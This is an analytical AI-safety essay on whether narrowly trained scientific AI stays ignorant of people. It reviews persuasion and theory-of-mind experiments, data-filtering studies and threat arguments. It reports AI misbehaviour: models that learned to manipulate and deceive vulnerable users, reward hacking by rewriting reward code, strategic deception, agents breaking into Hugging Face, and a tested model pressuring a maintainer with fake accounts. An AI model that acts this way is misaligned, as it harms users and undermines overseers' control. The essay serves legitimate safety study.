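Data on the positions of atoms can teach a system something about what researchers collectively value and how they work, but this is some way short of psychology. It might help the system guess that it has operators, but would hardly help it deceive one. For example, the data do not show whether a technician will believe that a sample is sterile.

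Whether a system learns even this much depends on what its developers train it to predict. Call a sequence *x* and its shape *y*. The probability of finding a particular pair in the archive is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*).

P(*x*) is the probability that the archive contains a given sequence *x*, which depends largely on researchers' interests. P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the sequence takes shape *y*, which depends mostly on physics. A system trained only to predict shapes from sequences gains little from learning why researchers chose those sequences. A system trained to generate realistic new archive entries has to learn both factors, so learning researchers' tastes helps it. The same data can therefore teach a system more or less about people, depending on the training objective. The separation isn't perfect, because the way a laboratory prepares a protein can alter the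 shape it measures.

Procedurally generated data reveal much less about people. A program could draw amino acid sequences at random and calculate their shapes with a physics simulation, so that the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), would reflect a random number generator instead of medical research. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a procedurally generated environment to be significantly less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, is an encouraging example. According to MIRI's essay *The Problem*, it went in three days from knowing nothing about Go to playing vastly better than any human, without seeing any human games. A protein simulation would still contain some traces of people. For instance, if its author ran everything at 37 °C, a clever system might infer that the author was interested in warm-blooded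 animals.

The greater difficulty is accuracy. The rules of Go are complete, so a program that follows them produces real Go. A protein simulation produces only what follows from the approximations built into it, and an AI trained on it will also learn their errors. Mathematics needs no measurements and parts of physics and chemistry need few, but biology and medicine need many, and people decide what to measure.

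### MIRI's note on medicine and biotech

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) describes how developers might reduce what an AI learns about people from scientific text. A weak AI would read medical papers and restate their facts and ideas in a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a second AI on those statements alone, so that it learned medicine without learning about human psychology, the wider world or ways to reprogram itself. The first AI would have read about people, but it would be too weak to be dangerous, as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was.

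Suppose a paper reports that a drug shrank tumours in 12 of 40 mice, which surprised its authors and contradicted a rival group's claims. The weak AI would record the drug, the dose, the type of tumour and the result, but omit the surprise and the rivalry. The second AI could still infer that somebody had chosen to study that tumour. Some medical facts would also be hard to translate because they concern minds. For example, patients who take a sugar pill often report less pain if they believe it is a painkiller. If the weak AI leaves this out, the second AI will be unable to explain some trial results, but including it will teach the second AI that beliefs affect symptoms.

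MIRI treats everything an AI needs to know as a "safety burden" and argues that some burdens are heavier than others. It guesses that these subjects would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would:

- computer programming, computer science and AI research
- human psychology and the prediction of individual people, which all large language models learn in training
- game theory, which helps with reasoning about conflicts, and decision theory, which helps an AI reason about its own goals

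MIRI offers this list as a guess and cites no experiments to support it. If the guess is right, "science-only" is the wrong boundary, because it allows computer science and game theory, which an AI could master while knowing almost nothing about people.

MIRI also does not expect the second AI's knowledge to stay limited to medicine as it becomes more capable. "The facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world," the note says, and an AI cannot keep getting better at reasoning about them without starting to infer that world. Some medical problems also reward general intelligence, so training for ever greater medical skill eventually produces it. A sufficiently powerful AI could then work out programming and machine learning for itself, as humanity did. MIRI hopes the scheme would delay this. Developers might get cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before the first warning sign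 appeared, and would then stop. MIRI's standard for a warning sign is strict, since it says Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's leading model of 2024, already showed such signs routinely.

MIRI's note considers how a single international centre could do the most good at the least risk if it did all frontier AI research under tight controls. MIRI would shut the centre down, because it thinks the most likely result is that everyone dies. It does not recommend the two-stage scheme, but discusses it because it cannot honestly call success impossible. It says it would trust no more than about ten people to run the project, and it doubts that governments should take its word for who they are. This position is consistent with *The Problem*, which calls for a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence until researchers can align it. The note is therefore good evidence that some of the most pessimistic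 people in the field think narrower training would postpone the danger, but it does not support the idea that a medical superintelligence would be safe.

### Inferring an outside world from little data

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had made a related argument in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 essay that is mostly a short story. In it, humans are much cleverer on average than they are now, and one night the stars start to change brightness, about one every second. If a brightening counts as one and a dimming as zero, the changes spell out about 4.2 million bits over seven weeks. Scientists notice that the string nearly repeats itself at regular intervals, as the rows of a picture would, and look for rules that could have produced it. The string is a frame of video from outside the universe, which is a simulation run by beings who think far more slowly than humans do. By the time those beings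 have sent a few more frames, humans have had a very long time to work out the physics of the outside world.

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence that drew every conclusion its evidence allowed would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it had seen the third video frame of a falling apple. A protein archive contains far more data than three frames of video. If he is right, developers who delete every mention of people from an AI's training data may leave in much more information about people than they think.

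Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit. On average, one bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Thirty-three bits are therefore enough to pick out one person among eight billion, but only if the bits bear on who the person is. Most of the bits in a protein archive bear on proteins. In Bayesian terms,

odds after seeing the data = odds before × P(data | trusting operator) / P(data | suspicious operator).

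If a trusting operator and a suspicious one would have supplied exactly the same data, the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change, however intelligent the AI is. An AI might infer from an archive that it has operators, but it could not learn from the archive which of them is easily fooled unless that had affected the contents. In a conversation, however, every reply an operator types gives the AI new evidence about that operator.

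Limits on data also restrict what the AI can discover about medicine. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a superintelligence would get no fast feedback on how its treatments affect human bodies over the long term and across different lifestyles. If the AI's data are too poor to teach it much about people, they may also be too poor for it to work out how to slow ageing. Collecting more data could help, but records of what patients eat, how they sleep and whether they take their pills would also teach the AI a good deal about human behaviour.

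A system may not infer everything it could. The people in Yudkowsky's story are curious and alarmed, so they devote much of their civilisation's effort to studying the flickering stars. A neural network that predicts protein shapes is instead trained to reduce its errors, so it will learn to represent the researchers behind its data only if doing so improves its predictions enough to justify the capacity used. If its objective is narrow enough, that may never happen, even in a very large network.

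This reply is weaker for an agent. An agent that needs more laboratory time to reach its goal has a reason to find out how that time is allocated, and people allocate it. MIRI's note raises a concern about the point at which an AI starts to think about the "implied existence of outside agents who might shut it off". *The Problem* adds that noticing gaps and contradictions in one's understanding is part of intelligence. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered a Claude model to bring every answer back to the Golden Gate Bridge. The model sometimes noticed that its replies made no sense and tried to work around the error. But Anthropic had planted a falsehood that clashed with the rest of what the model knew, whereas ignorance need not clash with anything. The chemistry of salt, for example, is complete without an account of who is asking about it. The risk comes from unexplained details,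 such as the histidines, which may lead a system that looks for explanations to investigate them.

### Self-directed learning

Barnett and Gillen, who both worked at MIRI but wrote in a personal capacity, give a different reason to doubt that an AI's knowledge will stay within the limits its developers set. They argue that an AI able to carry out projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project could not start with everything it needed to know, because some of the necessary facts and skills would not yet have been discovered or invented. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate quantities too complicated to calculate directly. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerves carry signals partly because they knew that some squid have nerve fibres thick enough to hold an electrode.

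If a human decides what the AI learns next, that person must understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities, and research will go little faster than the human can follow. The value of a skill is also often clear only in hindsight. As a compromise, a developer might let the AI request lessons and have a human approve them. Barnett and Gillen reply that if the human doesn't really understand the requests, the AI is directing its own learning anyway, although the human could still refuse obviously harmful lessons. They conclude that hard research involves a serious trade-off between usefulness and safety, and that a useful AI will probably choose for itself what to learn.

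What it chooses may include people. Barnett and Gillen describe an AI that is designing a fusion rocket and has to test the steel, then renegotiate with the producer or find another one. The AI's goal gives it no reason to avoid studying the producer. They define a goal about outcomes by the condition

MI(actions; success | final state) ≤ ε,

where MI stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another, and ε is a small number. In words, once an observer knows how things turned out, knowing what the AI did adds almost nothing about whether it succeeded. A rocket that flies is a success whether the steel came from a better alloy or from a bluff in a negotiation. Developers who want the AI to avoid learning about people must therefore add that as a separate constraint, and Barnett and Gillen think simple constraints are easy to get around. Their example is a ban on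 false statements, which still lets an AI mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. A ban on psychology textbooks could fail in a similar way, since an AI could learn how a supplier bargains from a list of past prices.

Barnett and Gillen argue convincingly that a scientific AI would need to learn, and fairly convincingly that it would direct much of that learning itself. They are less convincing that it would have to learn about people. Steel negotiations and readable mathematics inherently involve people, but developers could leave both to human staff if they accepted slower work. An AI doing Hodgkin and Huxley's research would have needed to learn about squid, not people. Barnett and Gillen claim only that current methods are unlikely to produce safe scientific AI, not that it is impossible, and they accept that AI can safely do simpler useful work, such as writing relatively simple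 code.

Developers could also limit an AI to proposing designs and theories while humans run the experiments. It would learn from whatever data they bring it, and would have less opportunity to investigate its surroundings than an AI with its own laboratory and budget. This works best where a calculation can check the answer, as with a formal proof. Nobody can yet simulate a fusion rocket well enough to settle its design, so the AI would depend on a long series of real tests. It would learn a little more about the people at the test site from each report.

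### Stopping at a chosen level of skill

Most of these arguments are strongest for an AI of unlimited ability, and developers don't have to build one. They could stop at a system that designs excellent drugs but cannot yet infer from protein data that its operators exist. AlphaGo Zero suggests that in a closed domain an AI can far exceed human skill without coming close to making such inferences. In medicine, nobody knows whether an AI could find the most valuable cures before it became able to make them. MIRI says only that it might.

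Stopping in time also depends on recognizing when to stop. MIRI complains that AI companies respond to a warning sign by trying one fix after another until the sign disappears, usually without learning what caused it. Suppose one in ten possible fixes removes the underlying fault, three in ten only hide it, and the rest do nothing. A developer who tries fixes at random and keeps the first one that makes the sign disappear will hide the fault three times out of four. The project MIRI imagines would instead halt at the first warning sign without looking for a fix, which would require unusual restraint from people who may believe they are close to a cure for cancer.

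A stopping rule is useful only if a model can become much more skilled at science during training before it learns much about people. Whether it can depends on how neural networks acquire skills. *On the creation of narrow AI*, by Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, uses a synthetic task to study when developers can train a narrow system from scratch.

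## Experiments and incidents that show how far harm depends on social skills

Keeping a system ignorant of people is worth the effort only if, as premise 1 assumes, that ignorance would prevent serious harm. Most of the relevant experiments cannot show how such a system would behave, because they use general language models, which learned much about people from their training text. But the experiments can show which social abilities persuasion and manipulation require, and therefore what developers would have to keep out of a science-only system.

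### Acting on what someone believes

Psychologists often test theory of mind by asking questions about a story. In one story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and somebody moves the marble to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket may understand that Sally has a false belief, or may only have learned that people look for things where they left them. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames, in which the player has to change a belief instead of answering questions about one.

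The player, called the persuader, discusses three policy proposals with a target. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it, giving nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five and at first prefers a proposal the persuader does not want. Learning two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose the third. The persuader therefore has to reveal some of the missing facts and withhold others, and cannot lie. In this study the target was a simple program that chose the proposal that best suited its assigned values. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered no information.

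Revealing facts at random rarely works. If a persuader draws *n* facts at random from the nine, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two facts that spoil the result, and the term in brackets is the chance that both useful facts then come up. Even at the best value, *n* = 6, the persuader succeeds only about 7.5% of the time.

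In the study, 124 people played about 400 games. When the screen showed persuaders the target's values and knowledge, people succeeded in 22% of games and o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, succeeded in 78%. When persuaders had to find these things out by asking, people succeeded in 29% of games and beat o1-preview by 11 percentage points. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3, a later OpenAI model, which succeeded in 65% of games with the information on display and 6% without it.

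The models' main mistake was asking too little. In the 2025 study, people asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. On average, o1-preview gave away 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. But when Moore and colleagues showed o1-preview an example of a well-played game, its success rate in the harder version rose from about 20% to 60%. When the interface made it choose on each turn between asking and disclosing, the rate reached 80%. These figures are rough because each variant had only 20 games, but they suggest the model could use the answers once prompted to ask, which makes its failure to ask unprompted a poor safeguard.

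Moore and colleagues think that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, and that o3 relies on learned associations instead. They concede that o3's weak planning, limited working memory or unhelpfulness could also explain its scores. o3 dates from April 2025, so its failure may be weak evidence about later models.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give fictional characters specified beliefs without conversation, by moving people and objects between rooms. One goal is for Olivia to believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The player can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks involve what one character believes about another's beliefs, or combine up to three goals. Six models attempted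 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each.

| Player | Success at producing true beliefs (160 tasks) | Success at producing false beliefs (440 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | Under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% |

GPT-5 outperformed people only at producing false beliefs, which requires controlling what a character sees. The comparison is imperfect because the people were online participants who had passed two easy practice tasks, and they used a click-and-drag screen while the models worked in text. GPT-5's results also varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a military base.

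This result is compatible with o3's failure at MindGames, where the persuader had to discover what the target thought. In Slater and colleagues' tasks, the characters believe exactly what they have observed and go wherever the player sends them, so a player can work out every belief from a record of who was in which room. This takes record-keeping more than insight into people, and the software behind the tasks does it automatically. A system that is good at planning experiments could probably do it too. If a laboratory's records show that a technician left before a sample was contaminated, the system can infer that the technician still thinks the sample is sterile. It needs only the rule that people don't know what they haven't observed. Developers may therefore be unable to remove this part of theory of mind without damaging the system's ability to reason.

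Developers may also find it hard to check whether they have removed a system's ability to act on what others believe. Slater and colleagues turned each task into a quiz about the same beliefs. GPT-5 got at least one question wrong on each of the quizzes for 102 false-belief tasks, but it completed 74 of those tasks. A low quiz score is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks this ability. There is reason to distrust high scores too, because in MindGames, models that do well on quizzes failed to find out what their target believed.

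### Persuasion without theory of mind

A system that cannot work out what people think may still persuade them. Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments in which people replaced the program as the target of persuasion. In one, the targets played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best served those values. In the other, they acted on their own views, which they had given in an earlier survey.

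| Target | People, with the target's mind on display | o3, with it on display | People, without it | o3, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 22% | 65% | 29% | 6% |
| Person playing a role | 35% | 66% | 34% | 51% |
| Person with their own views | 54% | 94% | 37% | 43% |

Without the display, o3 succeeded in 6% of games against the program and 51% against role-players, even though it asked the role-players only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted. Its lead over human persuaders in this version could be due to chance, but it succeeded far more often than the random baseline. The samples are small because the researchers excluded every game in which the target's first choice did not match the target's values. That left 184 games with role-players and 146 with people acting on their own views, and o3's 94% comes from 18 games.

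Role-players made o3's job easier partly by cooperating. Some volunteered what they wanted, for example by asking which option was best for the environment, so o3 didn't have to find out. When two options looked equally good, the program always kept its first choice, but people could go along with the persuader. Even so, given the same information, people never chose worse than the program would have, and 19% of the time they chose better.

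Cooperation is only part of the explanation, however. If o3 had simply used what people told it to choose the right facts, the same facts should have persuaded the program. Moore and colleagues calculated that the messages o3 sent to role-players in the version without the display would have persuaded it only 2% of the time. In some conversations o3 seems to have tried to change what people cared about, such as by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. Anyone might pick up this argument from reading debates about regulation, and using it doesn't require a theory about the particular listener.

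These experiments separate persuasion from the ability to find out and use what a particular person thinks, but not from having a general model of how people think. The o3 model was trained on an enormous amount of human argument and presumably learned which kinds tend to persuade people. A system trained only on protein structures would have facts but no such arguments to draw on.

### How much facts persuade

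A much larger study suggests that facts may be enough to persuade people. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

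| Change to the model or its instructions | Effect without the change, in points | Gain from the change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Personalising the argument | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computation in initial training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies with a predictor of persuasiveness (open models) | 7.3 | 2.32 |

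The researchers personalised arguments by giving models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also by training them on details such as age and political party. No method of personalisation added more than one point. Post-training, any training after a model's initial training on text, had a much larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart.

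Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the most checkable claims. For the strategies tested, each additional claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models that used their developers' own post-training. Telling models to fit arguments to the listener's values (moral reframing) or draw out the listener's own experiences (deep canvassing) worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive.

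The researchers assigned the strategies at random, but not the number of claims, so something else about fact-heavy conversations may explain part of the effect. The listener may still have mattered, even though personalisation had only a small effect. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more, so about two thirds of the conversation's effect could be achieved without any exchange. The rest may have come from answering people's objections or from having room for more facts.

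A domain-specific scientific superintelligence could persuade people with relevant facts alone. If asked to justify a new enzyme, it could list forty measurements, and a plant manager might agree to use the enzyme even though the system had no model of what managers care about. If the measurements were accurate and fairly chosen, this would be honest persuasion, and the company would probably want it. Premise 2 would still hold, because the system would not have needed to model people. But ignorance of people would not stop such a system from influencing them.

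Large numbers of facts can also mislead. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since explicitly telling another model to fabricate information produced more of them but no significant gain in persuasion. A scientific system might make fewer errors, but its users could rarely check forty measurements themselves, so a wrong one could influence them as much as a right one. The system could also mislead them with accurate results by listing only those that favoured its design. Choosing those results would require knowledge of enzymes rather than social skill.

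Applying a study of political opinion to science requires some caution. The participants rated statements in a survey, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through long, demanding political discussions with an AI. This is less of an obstacle for a scientific system because its users read its reports as part of their job. A greater uncertainty is whether a system without a model of people could choose facts as effectively. The language models had learned from human debates which facts people treat as relevant, while a system that knew only enzymes might give a manager forty measurements irrelevant to the decision.

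### Manipulation learned from feedback

A manipulator has to find a weakness to exploit, and one experiment suggests that a model can do this through training rather than insight. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on its customers' thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

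A hypothetical example shows why training can produce this pattern. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a helpful answer gets a thumbs-up from 70% of all users, while a manipulative one gets it from 95% of vulnerable users but only 20% of the rest. A model that manipulates nobody gets approval 70% of the time, one that manipulates everyone gets it 21.5% of the time, and one that manipulates only vulnerable users gets it 70.5% of the time, so training favours the last. This targeted manipulation is also hard to detect, because an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no vulnerable user.

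An AI system that picks out vulnerable users has a model of humans, but it may have no theory of mind. It could learn that users who write in a certain way rate a certain kind of answer highly, without representing what those users believe or why they are vulnerable. Keeping books about people out of its training data would not prevent this, because the system learns the pattern from the ratings. A chemistry system trained on chemists' approval could similarly learn which chemists accept a confident answer without checking it, but one trained on measured reaction rates would not.

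Williams and Carroll used simulated users, who may be easier to exploit than real ones. Hackenburg and colleagues later tested real people in the *Science* study, although they measured persuasion rather than manipulation. They trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor chose one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across the open models, this selection also reduced the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points.

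In that arrangement, the predictor contained the knowledge of what would persuade people, and the model writing the replies did not need it. A company could do the same with a science-only system. If the system wrote 12 explanations of each result and a predictor picked the one reviewers were most likely to approve, the reviewers would lose much of the independence that makes an ignorant system's work easier to audit, even though the system had learned nothing about them. To keep that benefit, developers would have to control how people select the system's outputs as well as what the system learns.

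### The strength of the evidence

Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for each of their eight loss-of-control properties by asking whether each experiment measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They found the evidence for dangerous powers of persuasion in AI systems only "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it doesn't mean that the risk is small.

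The rating rests on a randomised trial of persuasion and a test of whether models could sabotage people's decisions. Models beat the baselines in both studies, but the trial used a narrow sample under controlled conditions, and the sabotage test covered only a small part of what persuasion can involve. Uuk and colleagues also object that cooperative volunteers working under time pressure are a poor guide to how people behave elsewhere. They did not assess the *Science* study, which had a far larger sample and covered many more topics. But its participants were still paid volunteers taking a survey, so these objections partly apply to it too.

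Premise 1 also requires the other properties to be mostly harmless without social abilities, and the review does not clearly support that. It rates agency, self-preservation and reward hacking as "weakly plausible" too. In one of the reward-hacking experiments it covers, models practised on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, and in a small fraction of later trials they rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which does not require persuading anyone. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour or the need for caution.

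Strategic deception, or creating false beliefs to achieve a goal, has the broadest evidence of the eight properties. Only it would keep its "weakly plausible" rating under stricter marking, whereas persuasion would fall to "speculative". This gives premise 1 some support, although researchers strongly steered the model towards deceiving in most of the deception experiments. Uuk and colleagues add that an agent might deceive by withholding data or altering its surroundings instead of lying. An agent that can do what GPT-5 did with Olivia and the laptop already has a simple version of that skill.

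### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, through a mainly technical attack. In the same month, a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

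The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI agents can get past serious barriers without relying mainly on influencing people. That counts against any version of premise 1 that says dangerous behaviour always requires social skill. The other incident shows that a model may also try to manipulate someone who can block its plans. Keeping a system ignorant of people is supposed to prevent this behaviour.

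Two cases are too few to tell which kind of attack is more common or would do more damage. Both happened during security tests, which give models a reason to attack software, and neither came close to the catastrophes that premise 1 is about. Both involved general systems, so neither allows a comparison with a system that lacked a model of people. A system that knew only chemistry would have lacked the programming skill for either attack. The incidents are therefore at least as good a reason to keep software skills out of a scientific system as to keep it ignorant of people.

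## Experiments on whether narrow training keeps abilities narrow

Premise 3 holds that a system trained for science can stay without social abilities. The experiments closest to a test of it concern ignorance of biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons out of the text they used to train language models, then tried to teach the models that material. They focused mainly on open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and alter. A safeguard for such a model has to withstand people who want to remove it, so the study is a demanding test of whether ignorance lasts.

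### Removing one subject from the training data

The researchers designed a two-stage filter. A language model first drew up a list of key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on examples to tell risky biology from other text, then scored the rest and rejected the risky ones. A news story about hospital budgets that mentions pathogens once would go straight into the training set, while a textbook chapter on the immune system would probably go to the classifier.

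For the main phase of training, the researchers used only the list and discarded the 8.4% of documents it caught. In a shorter final phase with more scientific and instructional text, one version of the filter again used only the list and discarded 9.4%, while a milder version used both stages and discarded 5.0%. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

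O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and on this the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to reduce reading comprehension, common sense about physical objects or general knowledge outside biology.

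The gap also lasted through 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the same text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

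The retraining was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two processors and using about 0.06% as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be the supply of good text, since the documents and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering was much less effective at keeping the models harmless when the prompt supplied the missing facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no safeguard withstood retraining combined with a supplied abstract. Filtering had left the models able to read and use the facts it removed.

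### Filtering out people

Knowledge of people would be much harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of pathogens, because most documents mention what somebody believes, wants or fears, while only a small share contain dangerous biology. A filter that removed all such mentions of people would leave tables, proofs, sequences and some computer code, but little of the prose from which language models learn to reason. Developers of genome models have filtered out some viral sequences, but those are easier to identify than knowledge of people.

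O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish a model's knowledge from its propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways. Two other teams had found that filtering toxic text out of the training data sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that only a few documents contain, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which don't require precise knowledge. Social skill fits neither category well, because it includes knowledge that isn't confined to a few documents, such as the rule that people don't know what they haven't observed.

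The durability result may not apply to a science-only system either. Someone who wanted to retrain the system to understand people would not need rare documents, because novels and online conversations are cheap and plentiful. The system might also be given the missing information during use. For example, a laboratory agent with access to its operators' email would have information about their worries and habits in its prompt.

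However, the models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the abstracts only because they had already learned to read from ordinary text. A system trained entirely on protein structures could not understand an email. To give it social skills, somebody would first have to teach it a language, which might amount to training a new system. Ignorance of language could well last longer than ignorance of one subject, but it would also prevent the system from reading scientific papers.

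### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering helped much less in a larger and more recent case. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the unfiltered data. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

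Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. This extra training raised the hacking score by 57.2 points without the cuts and by 47.7 points with them, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the gain. Comparing points somewhat understates the effect of the cuts, because a model that already solves nine tasks in ten has little room to improve. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

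Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security material from mid-training and the later reinforcement learning stage but kept general programming tasks. Programming skill probably made up for some of the missing material. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code, work out how the program handles unexpected input and revise failed attempts, and it practises all of these skills when fixing ordinary bugs. The test also supplied the program's source code and a short hint, much as O'Brien and colleagues supplied abstracts.

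But the result does not show how well general ability would compensate if a model had never seen the material. K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training and tested recall of facts. The two results are compatible if filtering keeps out facts well but does poorly with a skill that overlaps with one the developer wants to keep.

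How much a science-only system would learn by accident therefore depends on which abilities overlap with science. Predicting how a protein folds has little in common with flattering an operator. Planning an experiment, however, is a good deal like keeping track of what a technician has seen. Software skills overlap most, since scientists write programs to analyse data and run simulations. A developer who wanted a scientific system that could not hack might have to leave out programming, which would make the system much less useful.

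### Whether training in mathematics improves other skills

Overlap of this kind can extend beyond neighbouring skills. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model with 14 billion parameters, further training on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems.

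| Test | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
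| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all of these scores. Imitation raised the science and planning scores but lowered most of the others. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 existing models, many of which were strong at mathematics but had gained little in other areas.

Transfer here is a model's average proportional gain on other tests divided by its average proportional gain in mathematics. On four tests that need little reasoning, including the last three in the table, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 29%. Nearly nine tenths of that comes from CoQA, where the score almost tripled from a very low start. Without CoQA, the figure is about 5%. The original model may also have known many of the answers but failed to give them in the expected form. If so, mathematics training improved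 the form of its answers more than its understanding.

Huan and colleagues offer some evidence about what transferred. Reinforcement learning mainly changed how likely the model was to use logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation changed its use of many words unrelated to the problem. Reinforcement learning also altered the model's internal representations less than imitation did. These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning taught the model a way of checking and revising its reasoning that is useful in any subject.

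None of the tests measured theory of mind or persuasion. The model was also trained on general text before the mathematics problems, so the study cannot show that mathematics alone would teach a system about conversations. It does show that more scientific training does not reliably make a general model narrow, because some kinds of training also improve its other abilities.

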